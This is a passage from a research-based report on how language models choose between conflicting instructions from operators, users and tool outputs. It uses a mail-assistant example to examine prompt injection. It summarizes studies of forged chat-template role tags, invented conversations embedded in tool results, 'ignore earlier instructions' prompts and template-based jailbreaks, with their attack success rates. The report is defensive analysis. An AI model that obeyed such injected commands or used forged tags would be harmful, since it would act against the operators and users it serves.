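The later command is often the more specific one. The operator's rule about outside mail applies to every message the assistant sends and doesn't tell it to do anything now. The stranger's command specifies which messages to forward and to what address, which gives the model everything it needs to call the mail program as its next step. People also tend to write general instructions first and exceptions later, so a model trained on human writing has reason to treat a detailed late request as an exception to the general rule.

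This is the least tested of the explanations. Experiments do show that a command's content matters as well as its position. Zhang and colleagues wrote stricter and looser versions of each instruction, with the stricter ones demanding that the model do nothing else. They kept the messages in the same order throughout. On the verb-extraction task, models scored an average of 31.8 when both instructions were loose and 9.3 when only the conflicting one was strict. Making the system's instruction strict as well raised the score to 16.3. But they did not vary how specific a command was, which is different from how strict it was.

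In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open models on conflicts among up to five instructions and tried to predict the outcomes of the larger conflicts from the results for pairs. Their predictions improved for every model when they accounted for whether each instruction came before or after the line that set the task. So it isn't enough to know which instruction came last, though the result concerns an instruction's position relative to the task rather than how well it fits the task.

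Attention patterns support the same conclusion. According to *Attention Tracker* (2024), a model's attention normally focuses on the instruction it should follow, but shifts to the attacker's instruction during a prompt injection. Attacks succeed more often when the shift is larger. A separator before the injected command strengthens the shift, which is consistent with the large effect that a line break alone had on the small Llama model. One reason for caution is that, in Xiang's experiments, attention weights were a poor guide to how much of the prompt's information a model had kept.

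Xiang also found that in the deeper layers of trained Pythia models, the prompt faded faster when it was followed by a coherent passage than by a jumble of unconnected sentences. Coherent text may displace the prompt because it offers recent, relevant material, but Xiang did not test this. The role of relevance is still an inference, though it fits several findings.

### When earlier text wins

Models often follow the most recent instruction, but there are many exceptions. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models usually follow the later of two messages, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly follow the developer message even though it comes first. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by source, which again suggests that training matters. When two conflicting instructions appear in the same message, every model in the study usually follows the first.

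Sometimes neither the position of an instruction nor its source seems to determine whether the model follows it. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives an example in which the system message demanded French, the user demanded English, and the model wrote a long blog post in French. With the languages swapped, the model again began with a long passage in French, this time following the user, before drifting into English. This is a single pair of examples, but the second on its own would have looked like an effect of recency.

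Models make more errors when a user proposes a change partway through a task, which suggests they have not cleanly learned that the latest instruction wins. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this on eight models, including recent ones such as Anthropic's Sonnet 5. In one example, a user buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then accepts or rejects the change. Spreading such tasks over several messages had already cut average accuracy from 91.7% to 55.4%. Accuracy fell a further 5.6 percentage points when the user accepted a change and 8.1 points when the user rejected it, although a rejected change leaves the task exactly as it was. Harmless clarifying messages alone lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so the proposals themselves account for only 1.1 and 3.6 points of these drops. The new errors often contained the rejected or replaced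 detail, as if mentioning a requirement were enough to put it into effect.

Old instructions also persist after users withdraw them. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on conversations in which users added, changed and dropped formatting rules. The model followed 89% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. After changes, it still applied withdrawn rules 11% of the time. Training the model to follow formatting rules in single messages raised this rate from 13.0% to 16.4% on a harder set of conversations. Training it on pairs of replies, one that wrongly applied a withdrawn rule and one that didn't, helped lower the rate to 9.4%. Following instructions and dropping old ones are therefore partly separate skills, and training only the first may weaken the second.

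Varshney and Yadav also tried giving the untrained model a correct summary of the rules at every turn. When the summary listed only the rules in force, the model applied withdrawn rules 14.8% of the time. When it also listed the withdrawn rules under a heading telling the model not to follow them, the rate rose to 38.0%. At least for a small model like this one, an operator who wants to drop a rule should delete it from the input rather than add a line cancelling it.

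## Position, role or label: what decides a conflict

In the mail assistant, the operator's rule comes first in the sequence, has the system tag and reads like a company policy, while the stranger's command comes last, has the tool tag and reads like part of an email. If the model forwards the mail, any of these three differences could explain it. The operator needs to know which, because moving the rule helps only if position matters, and putting it under the system tag helps only if the model gives that tag some weight.

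To separate the effects of position, role and label, researchers keep the wording of both instructions fixed and change one thing at a time. They can swap the order, send the same sentence under a different role tag, or replace the tag with ordinary text that names the source.

### How WhoWins separates them

Laddha and colleagues published a benchmark called WhoWins in October 2026 to test which instruction a model follows when several conflict. It contains 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five conflicting instructions. In one, the task is to write the body of a web response, and the five instructions demand five different styles of field name. In others, the model has to choose which tool to call first, where to write a file, in what order to run three steps, or whether to carry out a restricted action. Programs score every reply, so the results don't depend on a second model's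 judgement.

The instructions come from five sources. The system message contains an operator policy and a repository configuration (a software project's settings). The user's instruction has its own user message, a tool result responds to a call already in the conversation, and a note saved from an earlier session appears as another user message. Every instruction except the user's begins with a short label, such as "Operator policy for this deployment." In the scenario about field names, Qwen3-8B followed the instruction in the tool result.

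The 14 open models have 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. Five come from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, seven from Qwen 3.5, and two are OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The researchers ran the Qwen models with and without a reasoning step before the answer, while gpt-oss always reasons. This makes 26 configurations, which produced 1,887,356 scored replies. Most percentages are shares of "decided" replies, which followed exactly one of the competing instructions. To guard against chance patterns, the researchers wrote down what they had found in Qwen 3 before testing the other two families. They also set aside half of the scenarios and used them to check patterns they found later.

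### Inside one message, the first line wins

One experiment tested conflicts between the user's line and the saved note. The researchers put both lines either in the task message or in separate messages before it, and tried both orders. When the lines shared one message, models followed the first line in 72% to 95% of decided replies, and in the majority of them in all 26 configurations. When the lines were in separate messages, models followed the first in 23% to 63%. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B followed the first line 86% of the time in one message and 25% of the time in two. The words and the role tag were the same in both layouts, so the message boundary alone reversed this result.

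The same primacy effect appears within the operator's own text. When the policy and the repository configuration contradicted each other inside the system message, the later one took effect only 11% to 36% of the time. So a contradictory line added at the bottom of a long system prompt probably won't override the older one.

The three families behaved differently once the conflict ran across messages:

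| Share of decided replies | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines wins, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later line wins among user, tool and memory messages | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Operator's line wins, sent first in the system message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63% and 76% |

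The position of the task matters too. Qwen 3 followed the later of two conflicting lines 74% to 96% of the time when that line came after the task, and 54% to 75% when both lines came before it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a line after the task as a correction to it. The stranger's email has this advantage, because the tool returns it after the employee asks for the summary.

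The source of a line affected which one models followed, even with order balanced out. A user's line beat a tool result in every configuration, winning 53% to 79% of decided replies, although in six configurations the margin was too small to rule out an even split. Conflict doesn't explain the whole gap, because models also followed a tool's line less often when nothing opposed it. An instruction in a tool result still beat the user's in at least a fifth of decided replies, which is the more useful figure for the mail assistant.

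### What the system role adds

Putting the operator's instruction in the system message gave it no visible protection on Qwen 3. When that instruction came first, the model followed it over a later one in 6% to 17% of decided replies, compared with 11% to 31% for early instructions from the user, a tool or the saved note. Qwen 3.5 followed the operator's instruction in 12% to 42% of decided replies. Only the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank roles, followed it most of the time.

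The gpt-oss figures need correcting because they cover only the replies in which the models acted. In 18% to 23% of usable replies the models took no action, mostly asking for content they thought was missing. If those replies count as failures to follow the operator, the larger gpt-oss model followed the operator 51% of the time and the smaller one 35%. Counted the same way, the Qwen model closest in size to the larger one followed the operator about 30% of the time. The two families also use different chat formats and ran on different software, so training is a likely but unproven reason for the gap.

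Laddha and colleagues then tested the effect of the role tag alone. They put the operator's line, including its label, either in the real system message or in a user message at the same point in the order. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models followed the line less often when it was in the system message. This held in all 26 configurations, with gaps of 6 to 49 percentage points. Even the gpt-oss models had gaps of 11 and 14 points.

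The experiment has a confound, so it doesn't establish that policies should be moved out of the system prompt. Chat templates write tool descriptions into the system or developer message, so a policy there sits next to them, while the same policy in a user message comes after them. The loss could come from the role or from the policy's position next to a block of technical text.

No configuration showed a clear loss on formatting tasks, which come with no tools to choose from. This fits the idea that the tool descriptions cause the loss. But the tasks about the order of steps and restricted actions do come with tools, and on those the real role raised the operator's wins on gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points while mostly lowering them on Qwen. So the presence of tool descriptions can't be the whole explanation. The effect of the system tag seems to depend on the model and the kind of task, and it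 is sometimes negative.

Sending the policy last helped where the chat template allowed it. Qwen 3.5's template rejects a system message that isn't first. On Qwen 3, moving the operator's system message from the start to after the competing instruction raised its win rate by 20 to 48 points, though it won a majority in only three of ten configurations. On gpt-oss, the win rate rose by 12 to 20 points, to 88%. The same text sent last as a labelled user message won only 54% to 63% of the time, so the developer role helped considerably there. Restating a policy late is a known defence, but on Qwen 3 it relies on the same recency effect that helps an injected command.

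### Priority numbers and silent choices

An operator might instead state the ranking explicitly. In another WhoWins experiment, the system message included a rule that lower priority numbers take precedence, and each of two conflicting lines carried a number from 1 to 6. The rule had little effect on small models. The smallest Qwen models without reasoning followed it about half the time, no better than chance.

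Larger models did much better, especially with reasoning. Qwen3.5-122B rose from 76% of decided replies without reasoning to 95% with it, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 98.5%. In its reasoning, the 122B model compared the two numbers, applied the rule that the lower one wins and picked the matching line. The sampling settings also changed with reasoning, so the gain can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

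Even with only two priority levels, no model followed the higher-priority instruction in 95% of usable replies. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 87%, partly because some of its replies followed neither instruction. The smaller gpt-oss model followed the higher-priority instruction in 92% of the replies that followed one of the two, but in only 48% of all usable replies. Whether following neither instruction is a failure depends on the application. A mail assistant that asks a question instead of acting has not forwarded anything, but one that is supposed to file invoices overnight has left them unfiled.

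Models' replies rarely mention that an instruction has been dropped. At most 2.9% of decided replies to pairs of conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged, according to a keyword search of the answers. In one, Qwen3.5-27B listed all five contradictory instructions and then chose the user's, describing it as the most immediate and explicit. The search will miss unusual phrasings, and the researchers didn't search the models' reasoning, so a model may detect more conflicts than it reports in the answer, which is all the employee sees.

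WhoWins has limits as a guide to real assistants. Most of its instructions are single lines of English, written by Claude Opus 5 agents and reviewed by the researchers. Each source has only one label, and no instruction is an attack that claims authority or tries to cancel another. All 14 models are open ones that the researchers ran themselves, so the results don't carry over directly to the hosted models behind ChatGPT or Claude, which may come with extra system text that users never see.

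### A score for the system channel

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used a single number to measure the system message's effect on eight models. The researchers wrote 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English, and checked each reply with a program. Without a conflict, every model obeyed the rules at least 94% of the time, so failures under conflict don't come from misunderstanding the rules.

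Two measures matter. The System Compliance Rate is the share of replies that follow the system message's rule, and not the user's, when the two conflict. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.96 across the models. The System Authority Delta compares that rate with what happens when both rules stand in one user message:

System Authority Delta = System Compliance Rate − share of replies that follow the same rule when it comes first in a single user message

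As an invented example, suppose the system message requires JSON and the user message requires plain English in 100 conversations, and the model writes JSON in 30 of them. The System Compliance Rate is 0.30. The researchers then put both instructions into one user message, with the JSON rule first, and the model writes JSON in 50 of 100 replies. The delta is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, so moving the rule into the system message made the model follow it in 20 fewer replies per 100. If the model had written JSON 70 times in the original conflict, the delta would have been +0.20.

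Of the eight models, Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19) followed a rule more often when it came from the system message. Llama-3.1-8B (−0.29), Llama-3.3-70B (−0.26) and Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15) followed it less often. Gemma-3-27B (+0.02) and Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03) showed almost no difference. For Gemma 3, this is because the chat template has no system role and pastes the operator's text into the user's turn.

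The wording of both messages also mattered, and its effect differed between the groups. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried five styles of system message and five of user message. When the user message told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, compliance with the system message fell to 0.02 or less on both Llama models, while none of the three models with a positive delta showed a comparable drop. A system message that claimed absolute priority raised compliance by 0.27 on gpt-oss-20b but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

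The delta doesn't measure the effect of the role tag alone. In the conflict the two rules are in separate messages, while in the comparison they share one. WhoWins found that splitting two lines between two user messages lowered the first line's share by 20 to 61 points, with no change of role. A model that gave the system tag no weight could therefore still score well below zero. WhoWins didn't test these Llama models, so it is unknown how much of their −0.29 and −0.26 comes from the message boundary. The positive scores are more reliable, because any such effect would have lowered them. gpt-oss-20b, the only model tested in both studies, favoured the operator in each.

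Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that models openly mentioned conflicts more often than they did in WhoWins. Gemma-3-27B commented on the contradiction in 34% of its replies and Gemma-4-E4B in 15%, while the other six models did so in about 6% or less. Even so, Gemma-3-27B gave a rule almost no advantage for being in the system message.

### Reading and changing the choice from inside

A model that ignores the system message might be unable to distinguish it from the user's message, or it might distinguish them and follow the user's anyway. Balp-Straffon and colleagues investigated this in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system message least. They recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, at the last token before the reply. Then they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those numbers which message the reply would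 follow.

The probe's balanced accuracy, which weights both outcomes equally, was 97%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the conflicting rules, their wording and which one was in the system message reached 80%, because models obey some rules more readily than others. The activations added the other 17 points. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 95% and 93%.

Before Llama writes a word, its activations largely determine which instruction it will follow. The signal seems to be tied to the kind of rule in dispute rather than being a general record of whose instructions take priority. On the other two models, a probe trained on one category of rule and tested on another averaged 50% and 56%, close to guessing.

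The team then tried to change the outcome with a method called steering. For each of four conflicts, they trained a probe and took the direction in the activations that pointed towards obeying the system instructions. They added the average of the four directions to the activations at layer 12 while the model wrote. Compliance with the system instructions rose from 0.132 to 0.530.

The results behind the headline number were uneven. Six of the eight combinations of conflict and direction rose above 0.65, and the other two hardly moved. Each probe's direction on its own gave only 0.11 to 0.26. The direction that best separated the two outcomes reached just 0.156, so a direction that predicts the choice well does not necessarily control it. Strong steering also damaged the text. In one setting, 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops, so the team counted only coherent replies. In another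 case, the model avoided the past tense, as required, by switching to the future, which the checking program accepted as present tense.

The experiment covers one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and four conflicts about form, such as bulleted versus numbered lists. Within those limits, it shows that the model can produce the reply the system instruction calls for, and that researchers can partly undo its tendency to follow the user by intervening on its internals.

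### Claimed authority in plain text

A label can also be a claim about who is speaking. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such claims with the system role on six models from 2024. It combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as writing in English or in French, or writing at least 300 words or fewer than 50. Given only one rule of a pair, the models complied in 75% to 91% of replies. When the system message set one rule and the user message set the other, they followed the system's rule in 10% to 46% of replies on average.

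The content of the rules often decided which one a model followed. When two conflicting rules appeared in one user message with no ranking, every model preferred lowercase to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and leaving out a required keyword to including it. Models probably prefer lowercase because it is far more common in their training data. An operator whose rule goes against such a preference has to overcome both the user's instruction and the model's default.

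For the test of social authority, Geng and colleagues put both rules in the user's message and attributed them to different people. A CEO required one rule and an intern the other, or a paper in *Nature* recommended one and a personal blog the other, or 90% of surveyed experts backed one and a minority backed the other. They varied the order and swapped which rule had the stronger backing. The score is the share of replies that followed the higher-ranked rule, among replies that followed exactly one:

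| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every kind of claimed authority scored higher than the system role on all three models, and majority opinion scored highest. Geng and colleagues conclude that models learn social rankings from human writing and respond to them more strongly than to the artificial split between system and user.

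The first column has a different baseline from the other three, though. In those three, the researchers gave each rule the stronger backing equally often, so a model that ignored the claims would score about 50%. Qwen's 54% for the CEO is barely above that, and Claude's 32% and 37% are below it, so Claude tended to side with the intern and the blog. In the first column, the system rule always came in an earlier message than the user's rule, which makes most models less likely to follow it. There is good evidence that a claimed majority influences all three models and that GPT-4o-mini responds to all three kinds of claim. The evidence for the CEO and the journal is weaker than the comparison with the system role suggests.

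The 2025 version of *Control Illusion* tested a method closer to the priority numbers in WhoWins. Geng and colleagues put both rules in the user's message, named them "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2", and told the model which to follow in a conflict. Llama-3.1-70B obeyed the preferred rule in 14% of replies when priority depended on the system message alone, and in about 80% when the rules were named and ranked. With a ranking but no names, it did so in 37%. Whether the ranking was in the system message or the user's made little difference. In the printed examples, the preferred rule also comes first in the message, so the primacy effect may account for part of the gain.

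*Who is In Charge?* looks for the same contrast inside Llama-3.1-8B, using an enlarged set of 120,000 prompts based on Geng and colleagues' rules. It measures how much each instruction contributes, through the model's attention, to the first token of the reply. The system's rule contributed at least as much as the user's in 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's rule contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%. The system and user rules also had opposing effects more often than the majority and minority rules did, in 26% of prompts against 16%. The model's computation therefore does reflect the conflict between system and user, but the user's rule usually has more influence. The measure covers only the first token, and a reply can change course later.

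The same study tried to use the strength of social claims to make the model obey the system, but failed. It added a steering direction, computed as the difference between the model's average activations on majority-opinion prompts and on system-against-user prompts. In a test on word counts, replies got shorter whether the system or the user had asked for brevity, and random changes also had some effect. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered the same model successfully by starting from conflicts between system and user, sorted by who had won. The different starting point may explain the different result, since the probes in *Who is In Charge?* showed that majority-opinion conflicts and system-user conflicts lie along nearly unrelated directions.

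### Whether the latest command wins

The order of conflicting instructions helps a good deal in predicting which one Qwen 3 will follow but very little for gpt-oss-20b, so "the latest command wins" does not seem to be a general law. Laddha and colleagues made several forecasts for larger conflicts, one of which used only each line's place in the order. On a scale from 0% for a blind guess to 100% for a forecast based on how often each line actually won for a given set of sources in a given order, it scored 50% to 62% on Qwen 3, 5% to 50% on Qwen 3.5 and 1% to 27% on gpt-oss-20b.

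Knowing how a model resolves conflicts between every pair of instructions may not be enough to predict what it does when three conflict. Suppose one model ranks three instructions in the order A, B, C 50% of the time, B, A, C 20% of the time, and C, B, A 30% of the time. Another ranks them A, B, C 20% of the time, B, A, C 50% of the time, and C, A, B 30% of the time. The two models look identical when tested in pairs, because in both A beats B 50% of the time and A and B each beat C 70% of the time. But when all three instructions are present, the first model follows A 50% of the time and B 20%, while the second follows A 20% of the time and B 50%. A developer who has tested the system rule separately against the user's instruction and against tool output therefore hasn't tested what happens when all three disagree.

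For 50 of the tool and file-writing scenarios, the researchers made the text more realistic by placing each instruction as one sentence inside a longer document, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words or a page of notes. The operator's line then won less often on the two gpt-oss models, falling from 76% to 46% on one and from 85% to 70% on the other. On Qwen3.5-122B without reasoning, it fell from 47% to 15%. It won more often in some other Qwen configurations, usually where it had been weak. Among sources other than the operator, the later line won more than half the time in 25 of the 26 configurations. The cause of these shifts is uncertain because the added text changed the length and surroundings of the instructions as well as their realism. Still, the shifts suggest that tests with one-line rules overstate how well the operator's instructions hold up in the models that protect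 them best.

The recency effect is therefore a tendency that depends on the model and the layout. The mail assistant's layout favours it most, because the stranger's command arrives in a separate message after the task. But an operator can't predict the outcome from the layout. Even the forecast that set the 100% mark was right about which instruction would win in only 44% to 70% of replies, so a single successful test of a rule is weak evidence of what will happen in the next conversation.

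## Why no format marks a command as genuine

Like position and role, format can't reliably separate a company's own instructions from other text, such as an email. Chat templates mark the source of each message, but the marks are in the same sequence as everything else, so outsiders can imitate them. Even a correct mark doesn't guarantee that the model will give the marked instructions priority.

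### From a list of messages to one tagged sequence

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used library that runs open models, describes how an application's list of messages is converted into the model's input. The chat template, a short program that comes with the model, goes through the list and writes markers around each message. It then adds the markers that open an assistant message, because without them a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. The model receives only these numbers, not the list that recorded exactly where each message began and ended.

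Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* gives an example of the format that OpenAI introduced for the models behind ChatGPT. When a user types "Hello", the model receives seven numbers: 100264, 882, 198, 9906, 100265, 100264 and 78191. The first five stand for a marker that opens the message, the word "user", a line break, the word "Hello" and a marker that closes the message. The last two, the opening marker and the word "assistant", begin the reply. Only 100264 and 100265 are special tokens, meaning numbers reserved for the template. The word "user" has an ordinary number, and it names a role only because it directly follows an opening marker.

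The table shows how three templates format a short conversation, the mail assistant's rule followed by the employee's request. The ChatML column follows OpenAI's 2023 description, which survives in a copy that edwardzjl (2023) posted in *openai's chat markup language*. The Llama 3 column follows Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The last column follows OpenAI's guide to Harmony, the format of its open gpt-oss models.

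| Part of the sequence | ChatML | Llama 3 | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | Nothing | A marker for the beginning of the text | A system message giving the model's identity, dates and reasoning effort |
| The operator's rule | Opening marker, "system", line break, rule, closing marker | "system" between two header markers, blank line, rule, end-of-turn marker | Opening marker, "developer", a marker that starts the content, the heading "Instructions", rule, closing marker |
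| The employee's request | Opening marker, "user", line break, request, closing marker | "user" between two header markers, blank line, request, end-of-turn marker | Opening marker, "user", a marker that starts the content, request, closing marker |
| The cue to reply | Opening marker, "assistant", line break | "assistant" between two header markers, blank line | Opening marker, "assistant" |

The rule and the request are worded the same in every column, but nearly everything around them differs. A Harmony model also begins its reply by naming a channel, which separates its reasoning from the answer the employee sees.

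### What differs from one template to another

Markers can differ even between models trained from the same base model. Hugging Face compares two such chat models from different teams, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts markers around the user's messages, while Zephyr-7B puts a marker for the speaker's role before each message. Either model would perform drastically worse with the other's markers. Developers also change their own formats. Google introduced new markers with Gemma 4, and Meta replaced several of Llama 3's in Llama 4.

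The set of roles differs too, which affects where the operator's rule and the stranger's email end up:

| Format | The operator's rule | The stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | In the developer message | In a message whose role is the name of the mail tool |
| Llama 4 | In the system message | In a message with the role name "ipython" |
| Gemma 3 | At the top of the first user turn | In a user turn or a model turn, since there are no others |
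| Gemma 4 | In the system turn | Inside the model's own turn, between markers for a tool response |

Gemma 3 has no system role. According to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, operators should put their instructions in the first user prompt and rely on the model to interpret them. The rule about outside mail then has the same tag as the employee's request, so only their wording distinguishes them. Mistral's own library also puts the system prompt at the start of the first user message by default. According to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, the newer models have a system role, but tool results go inside the model's turn, so a stranger's words appear among the model's own.

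Some templates also restrict where a system message can appear. Qwen 3.5's template, for example, stops with an error if the system message isn't first. The code-change note *fix(channel): merge delivery instructions into initial system message* describes a program that hit this error because it added instructions about delivery over Telegram, a messaging service, as a second system message after the user's message. The developer fixed the error by moving the instructions into the first system message, ahead of the user's message. There they could carry less weight than the developer intended, because models tend to follow the first of two conflicting lines within a message, and Qwen models often follow a user's later line over the operator's.

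The official template for Qwen 3.6 stops with the same error, according to *buun Qwen3.6 chat template*, a Hugging Face user's replacement. The replacement accepts system messages in the middle of a conversation because agent software often inserts reminders there. Accepting them only affects what the software sends, and how much weight the model gives them depends on whether its training included that layout.

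Formats also differ in where they put tool definitions, the descriptions of the programs a model may call. Harmony puts a developer's own tools in the developer message and built-in ones, such as a browser, in the system message. Gemma 4 puts them in the system turn, and Mistral gives them a separate tagged block before the user's message. In the WhoWins tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed a policy less often when it came first in the system message than when the same text came first in a labelled user message. The tool descriptions beside it in the system message may be part of the reason. If so, two models could follow the same policy at different rates simply because their templates put the tools in different places.

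Suppose the company moves its mail assistant from gpt-oss to Gemma 3. The application can submit almost the same list of messages without getting an error. But the rule, which had its own role ranked above the user's in gpt-oss, now shares a turn with the employee's request. The company would learn of the change only from the assistant's behaviour. An error like Qwen's is less dangerous because it appears the first time anyone runs the program.

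Developers who use a hosted service never see the template and depend on the provider to apply it correctly. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns companies hosting the models that badly formatted input can cause cascading problems and will at least make the models worse at calling tools. The published templates may also contain errors. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user listed differences, mostly in tool calling, between the template distributed with gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's own specification. This is one person's report, but a company that checked its application against only one of the two would have missed any such difference.

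### Special tokens and text that looks like them

A template protects message boundaries only if outsiders can't write its markers, but every marker has a written form that people can type. If software joins all the text before converting it into tokens, a marker typed into an email becomes the same reserved number as one from the template, and nothing in the sequence distinguishes the two.

OpenAI knew of this problem when it introduced ChatML. It presented the format as a list that keeps special tokens separate from ordinary text, and called the version that joins them the "unsafe raw string" format. It warned that the joined version allows injections through typed markers, much as careless database code allows SQL injection.

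The remedy is to encode outside text separately, so that a typed marker never becomes a special token. Willison (2024) showed the difference with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. By default, the Hugging Face library converted the written form of the assistant marker into one token, 32001. With a setting added in August 2023, it converted the same characters into six ordinary tokens. Willison wrote that many implementations fail to do this. He expected the library's standard templating function to handle it correctly but wanted confirmation.

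Microsoft's guide likewise advises developers to keep users from including special tokens in their input and to check that each prompt is well formed. Large providers do something similar on their own services. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that people who run a model themselves can write the tags, but a tag typed into a hosted chatbot may reach the model only as a few ordinary tokens. Mistral's *Control Tokens* lists security as one reason for using special tokens, along with efficiency, since one token replaces several.

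Gemma 4 also reserves a token to enclose every piece of text inside a tool definition, call or response. Braces and quotation marks within that text then count as literal characters and can't disturb the structure of the data. This helps the program that reads the model's tool calls, because the program follows fixed rules about what the token means. But the same tokens would enclose an instruction in the stranger's email, and the model could still act on it.

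Encoding outside text separately prevents it from containing a real marker, but the text can still contain something that resembles one. Just as a person would recognise a slightly misspelled heading, a model may accept an imitation tag, because it learned from examples what a change of speaker looks like and has no exact rule to apply.

### How much forged tags help an attacker

In the mail assistant's sequence, a genuine tag opens the tool result, and the stranger's email follows. If the email contains text that looks like the end of the tool result and the start of a new message, the model may treat the rest of the email as coming from the employee or the operator. The application stores the whole email as one entry in a list, but the model never receives that list.

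Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, traced a related weakness to chat templates, which the model must follow but users need not. They studied jailbreaks by sending 520 harmful requests from a standard collection to eight models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Opus gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, according to a second model that judged the replies. When the researchers exploited the template, the share of harmful answers rose to as much as 94.1% for Llama 3 and 48.1% for Claude.

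One family of the attacks could not run against Claude or Gemini, because their interfaces did not let users alter the format. Another family worked on all eight models. Training models on examples of the attacks made them less vulnerable but considerably less useful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the attacks used requests that the makers had trained the models to refuse, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a stranger's email would succeed today.

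Indirect injection is the closer test for the mail assistant. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured it on agents that use tools. They placed commands in tool results, first as plain text and then with forged role tags. They also tried an invented conversation in which the user appears to have asked for the action and the assistant to have agreed. The table gives average attack success rates across six open models on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a similar test suite. Except for the 52.3%, the averages for the invented conversation were calculated from the results for each model.

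| What the tool result contained | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| A command in plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| The same command with forged tags | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| An invented conversation in plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| The same conversation with forged tags | 52.3% | 39.0% |

The last two rows best show the effect of the tags, because the conversation was the same and only its markings changed. On InjecAgent, the invented conversation succeeded less often than a plain command until the researchers added the tags, which made it succeed nearly seven times as often. Forged tags also disrupted the user's own task more. On AgentDojo, the six models completed it about 46% of the time under the plain command and 33% of the time when the command had forged tags, so a victim would be somewhat more likely to notice a problem.

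Forged tags raised attack success on InjecAgent from 0% to 57.3% against GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5% to 17.7% against Grok-2. Chang and colleagues point out that GLM-4.5's template has explicit role markers, while Grok-2's has only a light separator between messages. They suggest that clearer markers give a forgery more authority. But forged tags also raised success against Grok-2 from 6.1% to 19.3% on AgentDojo, so its plain template was not much of a defence.

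The result for gpt-oss-120b is more troubling, because OpenAI trained that model to give some roles priority over others. On AgentDojo, a plain command succeeded against it 0.3% of the time and a command with forged tags 51.4% of the time. Training a model to obey its tags seems to have made a convincing forgery more useful to an attacker. An operator who saw only the plain-command figure would have false confidence in the model.

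Chang and colleagues tested whether filtering out the exact tags would stop the attack. It kept working when they altered the tags in ways that would defeat a filter with fixed rules. It also worked with another model's tags, more often when these resembled the target's own, and against closed models whose templates are secret. An operator should still encode outside text so that it can't contain real special tokens, since this removes the most exact forgery, but the results with altered and borrowed tags suggest that much of the problem would remain.

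### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

Suppose a web page lets staff search mail by sender. If a careless program pastes the typed name into a database command, someone can change what the command does by typing a fragment of the database's command language instead of a name. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database works out what the command does, then treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value. If someone types a command, the database searches for a sender with that text as their name and finds no match.

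The protection comes from the parser, the part of the database that analyses a command's structure before anything runs. David C explains that, because the command and the supplied value are kept separate, the database engine can never interpret the value as an instruction. Other attacks that confuse data with instructions have similar defences. For example, some ARM processors tag areas of memory with their purpose and enforce the difference.

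A language model does not settle its instructions before it reads the data, so an email can alter its next token as readily as the operator's rule can. According to David C, training models to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data more clearly, adds a distinction that the underlying system lacks. Researchers have built "structured queries", which give a model separate fields for instructions and data, but the model still has to learn to follow instructions only from the instruction field.

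The analogy with SQL injection holds for forged tags. Joining outside text to a template before converting it into tokens is the same mistake as pasting a typed name into a database command, and encoding the outside text separately is much the same fix as passing the name to the database separately. The analogy fails for an ordinary sentence such as "Please forward this to the accountant", which contains no marker to encode differently and arrives in the correct field under the correct tag.

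Even if a language model had a parser, it could not identify the commands it should follow by their form. A database can recognize commands because they follow a formal grammar. In English, the right response to the same sentence depends on what the user asked for. If Anna's email asks for the mail to be forwarded, the assistant should only report that request when the employee wants a summary, but should forward the mail when the employee has told it to do whatever Anna wants. A format that prevented the model from ever acting on text in its data field would also prevent it from carrying out Anna's request when the employee wanted it to.

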